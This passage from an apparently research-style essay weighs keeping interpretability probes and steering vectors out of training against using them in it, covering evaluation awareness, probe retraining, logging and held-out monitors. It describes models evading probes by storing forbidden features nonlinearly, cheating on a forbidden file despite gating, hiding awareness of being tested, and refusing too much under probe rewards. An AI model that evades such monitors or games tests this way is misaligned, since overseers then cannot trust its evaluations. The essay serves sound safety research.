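Hua and colleagues computed the vector from the original model, before any of this training. In the trained model, activations for test prompts and ordinary prompts would differ partly because only the test prompts lead to type hints. A vector computed from that difference might suppress type hints directly, whether or not the model still treated the prompt as a test. The original model had not learned to associate tests with type hints. Computing the vector first also suits the case evaluators most need to handle, where training has changed how a model represents tests. A vector saved beforehand can't have been shaped by that training, much like a probe kept out of it.

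But an old vector may no longer fit the new model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning is central to how Olmo 3 and Qwen3 models represent evaluations. Steering had some effect at every stage of training, including the base model, though high strengths produced empty or broken answers. An evaluator who saves vectors at several stages can check whether they agree.

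Steered tests also need controls. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), steering made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct worse at distinguishing tests from deployment (AUC fell by 0.123) and raised the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points. Random vectors changed AUC by +0.009 and the success rate by −2.5 points. That rules out a general effect of disturbing the activations, but steering may still have a specific side effect. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) located neurons involved in both evaluation awareness and refusal. An evaluator could therefore weaken refusal by accident and wrongly conclude that the model had refused only because it knew it was being tested. Intervening on selected neurons restored part of the refusal rate while still suppressing talk of being tested.

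Vectors aren't always the best tool for this. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that vectors changed its test model's behaviour less than a note in the system prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation. Sometimes steering changes little because there is little to uncover. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applied Hua and colleagues' approach to two models, and suppressing evaluation awareness did not raise the measured bias in either. Steering one of them to be more aware of evaluation lowered the bias from 56.7% to 39.9%.

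Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes inhibiting these representations in honeypots (staged opportunities to misbehave) and in longer audits. Anthropic used the method again for Claude Mythos Preview. It later found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, though this has had only modest effects on the model's behaviour so far.

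A steering vector used in a test stays independent of training unless developers train on the steered transcripts or keep adjusting the model until it passes the steered test.

### Should developers reserve internals for testing?

People who treat "the most forbidden technique" as a rule want developers to keep all interpretability tools out of training. If training has removed bad behaviour from a model's answers, developers can still look for the problem in its chain of thought, and then in its activations. Once they have trained on the activations too, finding no problem there could mean either that the model has improved or only that its activations no longer reveal the problem.

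Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied in February 2026 that this reserve may not be worth much. He did not trust any existing lie detector, and he considered developers' uses of interpretability in system cards experimental. Developers who reserve internals for monitoring also give up using them to improve training. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, training with updated probes gave a better balance of safety and usefulness than steering at runtime, regardless of the amount of data. The effects of this training were also hard to undo. An automated tool for removing refusal raised the harmfulness score of the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.09 to 0.76, but changed the scores of the probe-trained models by at most 0.07.

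Nanda wants researchers to study such methods case by case. He expects trouble mainly when a model can do well on its task only by evading the signal. Gradient descent tends to find whatever is easiest to learn, so if good behaviour is easy to learn, even an imperfect signal may be enough. Critics expect companies to use any method that seems to work unless someone proves that it damages monitoring, which puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda thinks outside researchers could easily demonstrate such damage, and that the engineering is awkward enough to delay use in frontier training. Others doubt the delay, and by one estimate the work would take a few days.

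Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, argues that developers may train on some measures of alignment, whether of internals or outputs, if they hold out others and train on nothing remotely similar to them. It is hard to know which measures are similar. Two probes can miss the same cases, or training against one can damage the other. If each probe misses 10% of bad cases independently, both miss only 1%. But if both miss the same 8% of bad cases, the held-out probe catches just one in five of the cases that the training probe misses.

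Placing a runtime probe at a different layer from the one used in training may not make it independent enough. When Fel and colleagues trained against a harmfulness probe at layer 19, the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 upwards, because the gradient had passed down through those layers.

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes that developers train with tools that need little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, and test with slower ones, such as activation oracles. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The essay acknowledges that tools built on the same assumptions about how models store concepts could fail together, so it considers highly expressive tools more promising. It describes all such solutions as hypothetical and says they need extensive testing before any use in frontier training.

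The essay's main principle is to avoid fighting gradient descent. Suppose a model learns maths from examples written in pirate speech. Deleting the pirate direction from each gradient eventually fails, because pirate speech still lowers the training loss and the model learns to produce it another way. Goodfire wants methods that change what the model learns from the examples, so that training no longer works against the intervention. It cites preventative steering as an inspiration, and RLFR's frozen-copy reward as an approach that remained effective during training. Critics reply that the optimization pressure moves to parts of the model that nobody understands yet. The disagreement is hard to settle in general, because tests can only show that a method has not failed so far.

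*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) accepts the ban on such training for language models, barring a breakthrough in interpretability, but makes an exception for systems built more like a brain. In Byrnes's design, one part of the system learns beliefs by predicting what will happen, and a separate part learns which plans are desirable. The probe reads the beliefs, but its score affects only the reward, which trains the second part. No gradient from the reward reaches the activations the probe reads.

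In a later correction, Byrnes noted that if the system happens on a deceptive plan that the probe misses, the reward will reinforce that plan, just as rewards reinforced the missed toxic reply in the earlier example. He still considers the design safer because the reward can't directly create such a plan. Language models don't have this design's division between beliefs and desires. One commenter suggested gradient routing, which confines chosen updates to chosen parameters, but noted that parameters for desires alone may not exist. Scoring text with a frozen copy, as in RLFR, partly achieves the same separation in an ordinary language model.

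### Frozen or regularly retrained probes?

Developers who train on a probe have to decide whether to keep it fixed or retrain it regularly. Nanda is more worried about regular retraining. Training against a frozen probe puts pressure on one direction, so developers can probably fit another probe afterwards. Refitting the probe every 100 steps puts pressure on each new direction in turn, and therefore on how well probes in general can read the model. A commenter objected that if new linear probes have been able to follow the changes in the activations so far, they will probably continue to.

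The language-model experiments so far support retraining the probe, which made training against harmfulness probes work in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. Fel and colleagues ran a longer test on Mistral, with gradients passing through the probe. After 400 updates, the original probe's AUC was 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones, but new linear probes reached 0.83 to 0.87. Nonlinear probes scored only 0.02 to 0.04 higher than the new linear ones, about the same gain as in a model trained without the penalty.

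A smaller experiment by the same team supports Nanda's concern. They trained a small network on a task that it could do well only by using a forbidden feature. They removed the direction carrying that feature and recomputed the removal at regular intervals. With 20 or more steps between removals, the feature returned along a new direction, and a linear probe could read it well (R² of at least 0.90, where 1 is perfect). With 10 or fewer, the linear probe's R² was at most 0.014, but a probe made from a small neural network could still read the feature almost perfectly. The main network was also still using the feature, because its accuracy was 0.80 and the best possible accuracy without the feature was 0.652.

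The feature had survived in combination with others. For example, suppose the forbidden feature x and a permitted feature c are each +1 or −1, independently, and the network stores only their product, xc. The product averages zero for either value of x, so a linear probe cannot detect x. A later layer that also has c can recover x by multiplying xc by c, because c² = 1.

The small network needed the forbidden feature to do its task, but nothing in the harmfulness experiments rewarded harmful answers. Frequent retraining may therefore be most dangerous when a model has an incentive to evade the probe, as with reward hacking. The small-network results come from a single run, so the intervals can't be applied to a language model.

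Fel and colleagues distinguish five checks on a trained model, each of which allows more to change than the one before.

| Check | What it can find |
|---|---|
| The original probe | The concept as the model first encoded it |
| A new linear probe at the same layer | A concept that has moved to another direction |
| A new nonlinear probe at the same layer | A concept stored in combinations of features |
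| A new probe at another layer | A concept that another layer makes readable |
| A separate model that reads the text | The behaviour in the text, whatever the activations show |

An auditor with time and labelled examples can use all five. But a runtime gate relies on the original probe until someone replaces it, so evidence that a new probe would work gives little assurance while the old one is deployed.

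### Rules for logged data

Logs should record which vector, layer and strength produced each steered answer, whether a gate acted, and which model wrote each part. The main evidence for this rule comes from steering vector distillation, and the correction for steered answers in reinforcement learning also depends on these records. They take few resources to store, but they must stay attached to the text when other teams reuse it.

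Another company that trains on the text can't label an intervention it doesn't know about. Anthropic's original plan for Fable would have caused this problem, because the hidden safeguard might have used steering vectors. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* criticises the plan because it seemed to conflict with the commitment in Claude's constitution to say openly when it isn't helping fully. The essay argues that companies should take guarantees about inference as seriously as their published rules for model behaviour.

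The simplest way to keep a steering vector's effect out of the next model is to exclude steered answers from its training data, especially when that model starts from the same weights. This also discards the safety improvement that steering produced. If steered answers are labelled, developers can instead train on them while adding the same vector. Under the formula for preventative steering, the weights then have nothing to learn along the vector, because it already supplies the difference. Nobody seems to have tested this on steered logs, and if the layer or strength didn't match, the weights would still learn some of the shift.

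Excluding answers from training because a gate flagged them is riskier, since a task reward can reinforce the bad answers that the probe missed. When Fel and colleagues dropped every attempt that opened the forbidden file, cheating still took over in two of three runs.

Exclusion can also discard a lot of useful data. At the rates in Anthropic's trial of its weapons safeguard, a developer who dropped every exchange the probe escalated would lose about 55,000 in a million, compared with 500 if they dropped only refused exchanges. Many of the escalated exchanges that were not refused would be harmless questions on sensitive subjects, which a model needs to learn not to refuse too much.

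Developers can make better use of flagged prompts by having people, or a judge that reads only text, choose a good answer to train on. The probe then helps select the prompts but not the answers. Reviewers also need to read a random sample of the exchanges that the probe passed, to find bad ones it missed. If 0.2% of those are bad, as in the earlier worked example, reviewers would have to read 10,000 to find about 20. A text judge that chooses training answers becomes a training signal itself, so developers need a different judge for the final test.

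### Gates during reinforcement learning

If developers switch the gate off during reinforcement learning, the model isn't rewarded for getting past it, so the gate can still detect bad behaviour. But the model will behave badly more often during training, so developers have to train it where its actions can't do damage. They also still have to correct the reward that favours the behaviour.

Some developers will want to include the probe's score in the reward anyway. They can read the score from a frozen copy of the model, as in *Features as Rewards*, so that training doesn't change the activations the probe reads. The model being trained can still learn to write text that the probe scores wrongly. In longer runs with a frozen copy, Fel and colleagues' models began producing moralising passages and repeated refusals, which earned low harmfulness scores. Even the best checkpoints refused 14%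 to 20% of safe requests that sound alarming, compared with 2% to 10% after training with gradients through the probe. The frozen copy also has to process every answer again, which takes more computation and memory.

Freezing the reader may have benefits beyond monitoring. Fel and colleagues tested their models on a task absent from training, chess puzzles with a forbidden solution file. Models rewarded through a frozen reader solved 71% of the puzzles honestly, compared with 48% to 60% for models scored on their own activations. But the frozen reader was a larger model, so freezing may not explain the difference.

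### Held-out probes and retesting

A held-out probe should differ from the training probe in its examples and method as well as its layer. Fel and colleagues' results across layers are the best evidence for this. Developers also have to exclude the held-out probe's labelled examples from training, which is a real loss when examples of the behaviour are scarce.

A held-out probe becomes less reliable with repeated use, even if its scores are never used as a training reward. Suppose a misaligned model has a 10% chance of passing, and developers test 20 versions, all misaligned. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Developers can use an ordinary probe for daily development and save the held-out one for release decisions, where they see only whether the model passed. They then learn about problems later and have less information for fixing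 them.

Developers need to retest a deployed probe, including its threshold, after every update. Shire and Kim's frozen probes raised many more false alarms after routine updates, even though their AUC barely changed. In early experiments, Wong and colleagues also found that probes that averaged over a whole answer, or read only its last token, were very sensitive to length, and training easily defeated them as answers grew longer. The researchers switched to a probe that gives more weight to the most relevant tokens.

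A proper retest requires fresh answers from the updated model, labels that don't come from the probe, and a large sample. To measure a 1% false-alarm rate to within 0.2 percentage points with 95% confidence, a developer needs about 9,500 harmless prompts. That is manageable for a yearly release but hard to sustain on a five-hour cycle like Cursor's. A company that updates so often could run a smaller check each time and the full test less often, accepting that some faulty thresholds will stay in use for a while.

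### Accidental training on a held-out signal

A signal can enter training even when a developer's policy is to keep it out. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes cases involving another signal, the chain of thought. Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed the chain of thought to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, separate error had affected a much smaller share of Opus 4.6's episodes, near the end of training. With Claude Opus 4, the cause seems to have been unclear priorities about whether to avoid such training.

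Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, notes that Anthropic's risk assessment did not rely much on the chain of thought, so these mistakes may not be typical of Anthropic's safety work. Redwood credits OpenAI with apparently keeping its models' chains of thought free of such pressure, a judgement based partly on what Redwood has heard about efforts inside the company.

Developers also use internal signals to monitor training without adding them to the reward. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic periodically sampled transcripts from post-training and searched them for sparse autoencoder features linked to reward hacking, deception and other concerns. This is only monitoring as long as nobody acts on the results. If engineers change a training environment in response, the signal has influenced the next model, though far less directly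 than a reward would. Recording these changes would let them judge later how independent the signal still is.

Redwood suggests checking by hand what the reward function receives. If 8% of episodes are faulty, a random sample of 100 will almost certainly contain at least one. For an error that affects one episode in 10,000, the chance is about 1%, and raising it to 95% takes a sample of roughly 30,000. An automated test scales better. Developers can alter the chain of thought in a sample of episodes, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the reward changes. Redwood estimates that a fairly reliable process would take a couple of person-weeks to build.

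A developer could test whether a probe is independent of training by replacing its scores with random numbers in a copy of the training system, then checking whether any reward, data filter or choice of checkpoint changes. An unexpected change would show that the probe's scores affect training.
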